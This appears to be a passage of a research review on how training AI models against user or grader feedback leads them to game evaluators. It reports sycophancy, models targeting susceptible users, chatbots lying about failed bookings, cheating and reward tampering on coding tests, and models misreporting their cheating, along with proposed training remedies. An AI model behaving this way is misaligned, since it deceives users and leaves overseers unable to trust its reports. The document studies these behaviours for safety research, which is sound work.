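Zhu and colleagues don't use the per-turn rewards as they stand. They first subtract the conversation's average, r̄, and then add the result to a term A, which measures how the conversation's final score compares with other attempts at the same scenario:

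credit for turn τ = A + 15 (r_τ − r̄)

In a four-turn conversation with rewards of 0.05, 0.03, 0 and −0.02, the average is 0.015, so the adjustments are about +0.53, +0.23, −0.23 and −0.53, which add up to zero. Without subtracting the average, every turn would get an extra 0.225, and a conversation that improved the user's mood would get credit for this twice, once through A and once through the per-turn rewards. Subtracting it removes the double counting, so conversations differ in total credit only because of their final scores, and the per-turn rewards affect only how that credit is divided within each conversation.

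However, sharing out credit this way favours replies that reliably lift the user's mood, which get more credit than neighbouring replies in every conversation where they occur. If the payroll assistant had to admit at turn three that its first diagnosis was wrong, that turn would probably get below-average credit, even if the admission led to a better program and a better final rating.

Zhu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model in several ways to find out which parts of the method mattered.

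| Training | Charm | Defence | Repair | Support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | −21.4 | −35.9 | −43.3 | −22.4 |
| Final score only | 22.6 | −16.0 | −14.1 | −6.2 | −4.9 |
| Per-turn rewards, not centred | 14.2 | −2.0 | 7.8 | 23.6 | 10.0 |
| Per-turn rewards, centred | 37.8 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 43.5 | 22.4 |

When rewarded only for the final score, the model stopped improving after about 80 of 250 training steps and still left the average user worse off than at the start. It reached +22.4 with rewards at every turn. This is good evidence that reporting an evaluator's state turn by turn makes it easier to learn how to change that state, although each version was trained only once. The result fits the theory of Kausik and colleagues, in which an explicit state affects a system's learning speed more than what it would eventually learn.

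However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modelling the user's state. In every version, the simulator tracked how upset the user was and the state of the relationship, and the final score came from those two numbers even when training ignored how they changed along the way. A control would take its reward from a source that keeps no running state.

### Signs of early effort

The simulator's instructions give early replies some extra influence. While the user is very upset, vague niceties help less than they otherwise would, and if her trust stays very low for two or three turns, her tone hardens further. A model that calms her early can therefore gain more from the same phrases later. Other instructions limit this advantage by telling the simulator not to accept apologies too quickly and to let even a trusting user warm further only if the latest reply justifies it.

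Zhu and colleagues found that, before training, the model's replies grew steadily from 78 characters at turn one to 161 at turn eight. Late in training, replies were longest at turn three and then got shorter, although length was not part of the reward. The trained model was putting more of its effort into the first half of the conversation. It could have been shaping the user early, but it could equally have been solving the user's problem sooner and had less left to say, and reply length can't distinguish between these explanations.

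In one of Zhu and colleagues' sample conversations, a simulated customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, when the limit is 14 days. The untrained model repeats the policy and ends with a score of −81. The trained model asks what went wrong, promises to log a request for the missing feature and offers a credit for the wasted time, and it ends with a score of +38. Zhu and colleagues regard this offer as within the policy, and it is a better reply by most standards. But the conversation is a role-play, so nobody logs the request or issues the credit. The customer can react only to the promise, so an empty promise would please her as much as a real one.

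Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, use a simulated user's emotions in a way that leaves less room for this. Their assistant looks things up in a database for users with a specific goal. At a given point in the conversation, it produces several alternative replies, and the simulator gives the user's emotional reaction to each. Each reply is rewarded according to how its reaction compares with the others. Goodwill from earlier turns affects the reactions to all the alternatives, so much of it cancels out in the comparison. A separate reward for completing the task covers the whole conversation. The researchers report gains in both task success and user sentiment overall. The assistant is still rewarded for pleasing the user in the moment, but building up goodwill increases its long-run reward only if it helps to complete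 the task.

### How well the simulator stands in for people

Zhu and colleagues repeated their tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a simulator from a different company that had played no part in training. The eight-billion-parameter model scored 16.6, compared with 22.4 on the training simulator, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 18.9, compared with 28.7. The smaller model kept about 90% of its gain over its starting point, and the larger one kept about half. The smaller model's score dropped most in the support and charm scenarios, which depend most on a judgement of warmth. Both models also improved on two outside benchmarks. Much of what they learned evidently works on more than one simulator, but part of the gain was specific to the evaluator used in training.

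To compare the simulators with people, the researchers had 42 annotators play the user, talk to two anonymous models side by side and choose the one that handled the scenario better. The annotators made 4,416 such choices across 15 models. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the training simulator's ranking and 0.70 with the other simulator's, where 1 would mean the same order. Each figure leaves out the simulator's own model, since both simulators gave their own models an advantage. How a model positioned itself also influenced people more than it influenced the simulators. Gemini models, which often used phrases that put the model and the user on the same side, rose to the top two places in the human ranking.

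This agreement is respectable, but none of the 15 models had been trained against the simulator in this way. A simulator that ranks ordinary models much as people do can still mislead once a model is trained to find replies that raise its score. The annotators also judged partly by how the conversation made them feel, so their agreement with the simulator is evidence that it predicts users' satisfaction, but not that the satisfaction was justified.

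### Users who want to hear that they did nothing wrong

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, added the outside standard that the earlier studies lack. Some of RLVER's characters privately want validation. Of the 500 in the original pool, 66 want the other person to agree that they are not at fault and 57 want praise for what they did, together 24.6% of the pool. The researchers retrained the same base model in RLVER's environment with a newer simulator, varying only this share between runs (0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%).

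They then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community votes on whether they were in the wrong. The voters had found half of the posters at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster that she was not in the wrong and named no fault of hers. Two language models labelled the replies. Their labels matched those of two human annotators at least 96% of the time on sampled replies where the annotators agreed.

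The untrained model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. After training with no validation-seeking users, the rate was 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised the rate by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other. The amount of training was the same throughout, so the mix of users caused the rise. Models trained on more validation-seekers also drifted further from the original model, but the effect remained when comparing models at equal distances from it.

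The trained models could still tell who was at fault, but they agreed more readily with everyone. With RLVER's original mix, their endorsement of blameless posters also rose, from 61% to between 67% and 78%, and the gap between blameless posters and those at fault held up. During training, endorsement of characters who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%, which supports the suspicion that RLVER rewards encouragement well beyond the characters who asked for it.

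Asking for honesty made little difference. When posters at fault asked to be told directly if they were in the wrong, training still raised the model's endorsement rate by 11.1 points, compared with 12.7 points without the request. Even in the untrained model, the request lowered the rate by less than 4 points. If this carries over, an accountant who asks her assistant to be frank would get a level of frankness that other people's reactions had already set.

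The size of the effect varied considerably between training runs. Two runs with 50% validation-seekers that differed only in random seed raised endorsement of posters who asked for honesty by 10.6 and 20.9 points. The tests used single replies, one main model and one family of simulator. Zhang and colleagues also examined empathetic models that other groups had released. Five of the six usable models, including versions of RLVER, gave more endorsement than their base models to posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The researchers had predicted that two particular models would show this, but only one clearly did. Common tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the shift, partly because one counts a warm reply as validating even when the reply names the poster's fault.

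### When the model knows what the user wants

In those experiments, the trained model wasn't told what each user wanted, and the opening message revealed little about it. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that were given the user's goal, either in the model's instructions or in the user's first message. These versions endorsed at least 96% of the posters who stated that they wanted validation, whether or not the posters were at fault. Among at-fault posters with other goals, they endorsed a smaller share than the untrained model did, by 5 to 31 percentage points according to one judge. Williams and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on user feedback can learn to target susceptible users in this way.

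Neither version was more honest overall. A model without information about the user's goal endorses everyone more readily, while a model with that information flatters only the users who will reward it. Training did not make either version's endorsements follow actual fault more closely. The targeted version is arguably worse for oversight, because a developer who tests it with sceptical evaluators would see candid replies and conclude that there was no problem.

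This part of the study bears most directly on giving a system access to b_t, as Early and colleagues' design would. The parallel is loose, because the information concerned a fixed wish rather than a belief that changes from turn to turn. Targeting did not appear in the one run where an arbitrary tag marked the type of user without describing it, though that run had gone differently in other respects.

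A system may also get better at influencing users without getting better at tracking their emotional state. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) audited RLVER's models with simulated users who gaslight, escalate or press for unconditional validation. Across 480 dialogues covering trained and untrained models, the best RLVER model scored 0.963 and an untrained model of the same size scored 0.761. None of the RLVER model's conversations collapsed, and it detected hidden intentions 47% more often. But the two models did not differ significantly on a separate score for how well a model's output tracks the user's emotional state (p = 0.65).

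The audit concerns users who try to manipulate the model, so it can't show whether the model manipulates them. S K and colleagues also caution that their score reflects what the model shows in its replies, not what it represents internally. Still, the result resembles Moore and colleagues' finding that language models can persuade people without planning around those people's beliefs. RLVER's simulator closely tracked the user's state during training, but the model that learned from it may not have needed to track that state itself.

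### The same training without the emotion score

Zhang and colleagues ran one check that comes close to the experiment that would answer the question about modelling. They replaced the emotion score with a 1-to-10 rating of the whole dialogue. The language model that gave the rating had no access to the character's hidden goal or emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. They used this reward to train three models on a pool without validation-seekers and three on a pool where half the users were validation-seekers. They then compared the difference between the two groups with the corresponding difference under the emotion score.

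Raising the share of validation-seeking users from 0% to 50% increased endorsement of posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The increase was 17.4 points when the reward was the emotion score and 13.1 points when it was the goal-blind rating. The second judge measured increases of 20.8 and 18.4 points. Between three quarters and nine tenths of the effect therefore remained after the explicit state was removed from the reward. When no users wanted validation, training on the goal-blind rating did not change endorsement, so the rating instructions themselves did not cause the increase.

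On its face, this means that tracking the user's emotion is not necessary for the harm and adds fairly little to it. A developer who removed the emotion score and had a neutral judge rate the transcripts would still have most of the problem. Even the small difference may not be real, because its error margins account for the choice of posts but not for random variation in training. The two 50% runs mentioned above differed by more than twice as much as the two rewards did. The two rewards may also have differed in spread, which would affect how strongly training changed the models.

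The rater could still largely infer the user's state, because it read the whole dialogue, including the simulated user's replies, which the simulator writes to match the emotion score. A user who has just heard that she did nothing wrong sounds relieved, and a rater that reads her relief will probably rate the conversation higher. The ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the emotion scores, and the researchers themselves think it plausible that the ratings reflected the users' hidden preference in this way. They therefore compared an explicit state with one that the rater could largely work out from the text, and Kausik and colleagues' theory predicts similar incentives in that case.

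The result therefore shows that leaving b_t out of the reward gives little protection as long as the evaluator's reactions remain in the transcript. It cannot show what tracking adds to a reward that ignores those reactions. A third set of models, trained on ratings of the assistant's replies with the user's messages removed, would come closer to providing that baseline. Even then, Zhang and colleagues' single-reply tests could not detect early shaping, because they have no later turns for an opening reply to influence.

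## Manipulated feedback and reward tampering without a model of the evaluator

Most training leaves the evaluator's changing state out of the reward. Developers train systems on users' thumbs-up clicks, on reward models fitted to comparisons of single replies, or on whether a program passes its tests. If systems trained this way also learn to influence their evaluators, a developer can't avoid the problem just by not modelling beliefs.

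### Training on a simulated user's ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to please simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. A second language model rated each reply from the user's point of view, on a scale of 1 to 10. Unlike the simulator in RLVER, it kept no running score of the user's mood. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations by average rating as if they had received a thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. Training made the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The researchers then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

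There were four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, users described a harmful urge, such as drinking or stealing, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot tried to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or gambling.
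- In political conversations, users revealed their opinions and liked replies that agreed.

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these, apart from some of the advice conversations. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged violence and theft. In the booking conversations, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or suggested that they might not want to travel. Three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after this training.

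The advice conversations, which had two turns, come closest to early shaping. After the chatbot's first reply, a language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead with the harmful action. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings of the chatbot for the rest of the conversation. Training used the average rating over both turns, so it rewarded the first reply for this effect. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

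As in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the model learned this strategy without any estimate of the user's state. But the researchers built this opportunity into the simulation and acknowledge that it is unrealistic. They also didn't measure how much of the gain came from the second rating, so the first reply may have earned reward by itself. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method, so the result doesn't show that longer conversations are safe.

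### Finding the users who will reward it

Few people in therapy would give a chatbot a high rating for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers mixed susceptible users with users who gave high ratings to sound advice. Background notes contained hints about whether a user was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the smallest share tested, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while treating the others appropriately.

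The chatbot could identify susceptible users without being told they were gullible. In one version, half the users were susceptible, and the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The chatbot learned to target the susceptible users, who were the ones who liked red. In another version, neither the notes nor the opening message distinguished the two groups, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

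An early turn can raise later ratings without changing the evaluator, because her answer helps the system choose its next move. The payroll assistant might ask the accountant which reports she usually checks and then take care over only those. A designer could remove the need to ask by giving the assistant an estimate of b_t, much as Zhang and colleagues told a model each user's goal.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target because a system usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. It can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. This protection disappears when the annotator is also the person talking to the system, as the accountant is.

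### Safeguards that moved the problem

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. Four versions of this filter often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. The filter's input included the failed tool calls, and its instructions described hiding an error as deception, yet it often missed this subtler behaviour. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the borderline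 conversations that remained.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Scores on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they matched the original model's. Adding safety training improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour in therapy conversations. One would expect tests to miss targeted behaviour, because a chatbot that is harmful only to 2% of users will misbehave in about one in fifty conversations drawn at random from its users, and possibly in none of a test's conversations if they lack the cue it has learned to respond to.

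The chatbot's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked it to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. It sometimes seemed willing to deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit.

### People who check the answers

All of those users were simulated. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make a model's mistakes harder for real people to spot. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

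The researchers used two reward models for the questions: one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The reward for the programs depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. The table compares people's judgements before and after training. A false positive is a wrong output that the evaluator judged to be right.

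| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely improved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests. On the questions, the trained model was better at inventing convincing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

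The study became a standard example of RLHF going wrong by accident, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) weaken it considerably in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the questions were not given the story, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded right. The model being trained was given so little of each story that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from its excerpt. When they reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. For the programs, the set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

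Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward, using a newer model that wrote out its reasoning. They gave both this model and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They tested only this one version and didn't repeat the human study.

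In a reply published with the critique on the forum LessWrong, the original researchers say that cutting off long texts is common in practice. They withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who have no time to read a long source. They stand by their description of the deception as unintended.

The table is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads annotators. It is better evidence that if the reward can't measure correctness, training will improve whatever the reward can measure. Lang and colleagues' theory also supports this narrower claim. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. For the payroll assistant, it would matter a great deal whether the reward model received the program and its test results or only the assistant's explanation of them.

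### How preference training amplifies agreement

Agreeing with people is one of the simplest ways to win their approval. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They start from the ideal result of standard RLHF, in which training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the reply's reward, and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards.

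Divide the possible replies into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it. Let m_1 be the original model's average value of e^(βr) among agreeing replies, and m_0 the average among corrections. Then

new odds of agreeing = old odds × m_1 / m_0

Suppose the original model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, so the odds are 0.25, and every agreeing reply scores half a point more than every correction. With β = 2, the odds are multiplied by e, or about 2.72, and the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 4, it agrees 65% of the time. If corrections scored half a point more instead, agreement would fall to 8% at β = 2. A model that never agreed originally would not change.

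When β is small, only the difference in average reward between agreeing replies and corrections matters. When β is large, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can outweigh many good corrections, because e^(βr) grows exponentially with the reward r. Heavy training can therefore make a system more sycophantic even if its reward model prefers corrections on average.

The difference in reward comes from the human comparisons. If the reward model fits those comparisons well, it favours agreement when the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing reply over a correction are positive. That average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose people choose an agreeing reply 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against an excellent tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is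 −0.09 and the reward slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a mistaken user higher than correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

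They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. The same amount of optimisation can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on what the reward favours.

The researchers suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because she may share the misconception or enjoy having it confirmed. They haven't tested this. If they are right, the accountant is a riskier evaluator of claims about her own payroll system than a colleague would be.

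Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is log(m_1 / m_0) / β, which is half a point in the example above. This would keep agreement at 20% but wouldn't reduce it. The remedy also requires knowing which of the user's beliefs are false and detecting agreement reliably, even though training rewards the model for agreeing in ways the detector misses. The researchers did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

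The analysis allows for a user who reveals a belief over several turns, but it treats the conversation so far as fixed. It explains why a model agrees with what an evaluator already thinks, but doesn't cover a model that first changes what she thinks and is rewarded later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

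The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general. These findings come from an early assessment rather than an experiment, and the account gives no estimate of how much each change contributed.

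The usual checks didn't stop the release. Automated tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. Users' approval had therefore helped both to train the model and to get it released. If a model has learned to please users, measuring whether they are pleased can't reveal the problem.

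OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This failure is nearly the reverse of early shaping, because a flattering reply can earn a thumbs-up immediately, so scoring every reply separately would presumably not have prevented it.

### From the judgement to the grader

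Williams and colleagues call their chatbots' behaviour "feedback gaming" because the chatbots exploited flaws in how users judged them without changing those users in any deep or lasting way. Reward tampering goes further and changes the process that produces the reward. The clearest examples are in programming, where the evaluator is often a set of automated tests and has no beliefs to influence.

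In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether language models that had learned milder misbehaviour, such as flattery, would go on to tamper with their own reward. Williams and colleagues note that the tampering required a carefully designed series of training tasks and was very rare.

Cheating on programming tasks has since become common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects many of the results. In one test that the evaluation group METR published in June 2025, a model cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate was also 80% when the model was told not to cheat, 70% when it was told not to "reward hack", and 95% when it was told to use only the methods the task's designer intended. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of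 a programming benchmark, in some cases by trying to obtain the grading criteria.

Not all of this is tampering. The coding company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of software repairs and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. Copying a solution leaves the grader unchanged, so it isn't tampering in the strict sense, unlike rewriting the tests or making a checking function report success whatever the program does. Rogero quotes reasoning from OpenAI models in training that includes plans to alter a checking function in this way. Most published rates combine copying with tampering, so they don't show how common tampering is.

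The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also defines cheating broadly, counting any shortcut that is outside a task's scope or against its rules, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). In cybersecurity tests with 475 runs per model, cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and the studies Rogero reviews disagree about whether there is one.

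AISI found that, when asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. The models may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. An evaluator who relies on the system's own account could still overrate its work, whether or not training targeted her beliefs.

Cheating also distorts evaluators' estimates of a system's ability. METR estimates the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026) reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

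### How the habit spreads

If cheating succeeds during training, the higher score makes similar behaviour more likely later. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models still cheat when cheating can't succeed, by giving them unseen programming problems in an environment that contained no answers. Nearly every model still searched for one, mostly on the hardest problems, and some tried more specialised searches when the obvious places were empty. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in training environments where answers did leak. That seems likely, although testing finished models can't show how they learned it.

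A habit of cheating can spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. Rogero reports that Anthropic, in work published in November 2025, found large increases in deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research in a model that had learned to cheat during training. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so an evaluator who only chatted with the model would have had little reason to worry. Anthropic had more success when it told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, so that cheating no longer meant disobeying instructions. Later work has found gaps in that method.

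Some of the same behaviour also occurs in ordinary use. The research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for cases where an assistant exaggerated its success or weakened the checks on its work. It found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential examples.

### Learning what the grader wants

One of the programming results comes close to involving a model of the evaluator. According to Rogero, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions on one task to reveal the hidden tests. Like the therapy chatbot that talked to users to find out who was susceptible, it took an early step that could raise a later score by giving it information about the evaluator. The step didn't change the grader's standards, because a set of tests can't become more trusting.

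In one study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained OpenAI's o3 model to believe certain things about what users and developers preferred and what the grading algorithm rewarded. They then observed what o3 did when human instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed.

Leaving b_t out of the reward therefore doesn't stop a system from using its own beliefs about the evaluator. However, the grader in that study had fixed preferences, while the accountant's trust can change between turns. None of the experiments on user feedback, human checking or programming paired the same finished work with different openings to test for early shaping.

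## Training objectives that remove the reward for shaping beliefs

A designer can discourage early shaping of the evaluator's beliefs by changing which effects of an action count towards the reward, without making her any harder to influence. Many proposals for doing this come from work on reward tampering.

### Paths from an action to the reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse reward tampering with causal influence diagrams, which show how a system's actions could affect its reward. A square stands for a decision by the system, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for anything else that matters, such as the evaluator's beliefs. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it decides.

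In a diagram of the payroll job, one path leads from the assistant's opening message to the accountant's trust and then to her rating. Another leads from its edits to the finished program and then to her rating. The designer wants to keep the path through the program and cut the path through her trust.

A system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. Influencing the accountant's trust can be such a goal only if the diagram has a path from an action through her trust to the reward. A path makes the goal possible but not certain, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that whenever a single-decision diagram contains such a path, at least one set of relationships that fits the diagram gives the system this goal.

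The same criterion applies to intent, which some philosophers consider necessary for manipulation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and proves that a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Removing the path therefore removes both the incentive and this kind of intent, though the system may still mislead the evaluator by accident.

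### When only the reward function can change

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. Two settings determine whether each rock or diamond adds or subtracts a point, and at first they wrongly reward rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change the settings itself by standing on them.

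A standard agent sets both rocks and diamonds to plus one and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy makes the agent judge future outcomes by the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing from a more generous one later. There are two versions of this remedy, and they behave very differently:

- An agent that plans for changes to its reward function knows that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks. It avoids the user and keeps collecting them.
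- An agent that ignores such changes plans as if its current reward function will last. It has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects the settings, and it then collects diamonds as intended.

The agent that ignores changes can behave inconsistently. It may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds.

A different remedy, direct learning, has no reward function for the agent to alter. The agent tries to do what the user really wants and treats anything the user tells it as evidence of those wishes. In the grid world, it goes straight to the user to learn what they want. The designer must specify in advance how the user's statements relate to the user's wishes, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.

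The last remedy uses a counterfactual reward. The agent works out which reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It then maximises that reward function, so its actual actions can't change that function.

### When the evaluator's beliefs can change too

This analysis assumes that what the user really wants stays fixed. But an accountant's view of what counts as a good repair can change during the job, partly because of what the assistant tells her. Several of the remedies are weaker once the analysis includes the effect of the assistant's actions on her beliefs.

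It is more dangerous for the assistant to plan for changes to its reward. Suppose its current reward favours quick repairs, and the accountant would prefer slower ones if she knew that a quick repair had caused wrong payslips. An assistant that acts to preserve its current reward has an incentive to keep her from finding out about the payslips.

Direct learning also fails if the assistant's reward depends on what she wants and the assistant can change that, because it then gains by making her easier to satisfy. It might persuade her that she doesn't need overtime totals for each department, and then a simpler program would satisfy her.

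Ignoring future changes still works in the diagram, because the assistant's reward no longer depends on what the accountant comes to believe. But this requires her beliefs to affect nothing else that the reward counts. Everitt and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that reward functions don't directly affect the state of the world. An accountant who trusts the assistant asks fewer questions, which changes the work itself, so the opening message can still affect the reward through her beliefs. The remedy also doesn't stop the assistant from giving misleading evidence to its current reward function, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

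A counterfactual reward would use the standards the accountant would have had after a harmless conversation, such as one with a plain opening. In principle, this removes the incentive to shape her beliefs, but someone has to predict how those beliefs would have developed, which requires an estimate of the update rule f, and decide which conversation is harmless. Choosing a harmless conversation is harder than choosing a harmless policy in the grid world, because even a neutral question can change what she thinks about.

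### Cutting only the path through beliefs

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes a training objective that doesn't reward a system for using a chosen part of the world, called the delicate state, as a means to its goal. The designer chooses the delicate state. When training calculates the reward for an action, it gives the delicate state the value it would naturally have had and lets the action affect everything else as usual.

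In one example, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long route for a reward of 1 or a short route for a reward of 10. A person may be blocking the short route, and the agent could push them aside. Training calculates the reward as if the person were still in the way, so pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person wasn't in the way to begin with, the short route still earns 10.

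The method relies on the delicate state being stable, meaning that it is unlikely to go badly wrong unless something is trying to change it. A safe is stable in this sense because random fiddling rarely opens it. An evaluator's beliefs are less stable, because people can draw wrong conclusions from evidence even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Still, training would no longer favour the openings that mislead the evaluator most.

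It is also hard to decide which beliefs are delicate. For a recommender system, the designer might protect users' preferences while still rewarding the system for earning their loyalty. But test results and polish both affect an accountant's belief that the program works, and only the test results should. Protecting that whole belief would also remove the reward for convincing her with good evidence.

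### Giving the feedback to a new agent

Developers can also choose never to train a system on feedback from an evaluator it has already influenced. Instead, they use her ratings to train a new copy from scratch. Anthropic trained a new model for each round of feedback in its work on a helpful and harmless assistant, though for other reasons. A system trained this way can't benefit in later rounds from how it changed her beliefs in earlier ones.

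This method protects less within a single conversation than it seems to. A reward model fitted to the accountant's ratings can still learn to favour polish and reward the new copy for it, even though the old copy gained nothing from her changed beliefs. The method also rules out feedback during the task, because no one can use her rating until the system has finished at least one full conversation.

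A system may also have an incentive to influence what other systems learn. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, describes two people who want different mixtures of two types of vaccine, each with an AI assistant to make them. One assistant can poison the other's user, who then can't tell their own assistant what to make. Ward's remedy is to have each assistant assume that people's values are similar, so that it learns more about its own task by watching the other person than by interfering. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected, as Ward had already noted, that this would be temporary at best, because an assistant that had learned all it could would have no more reason to watch.

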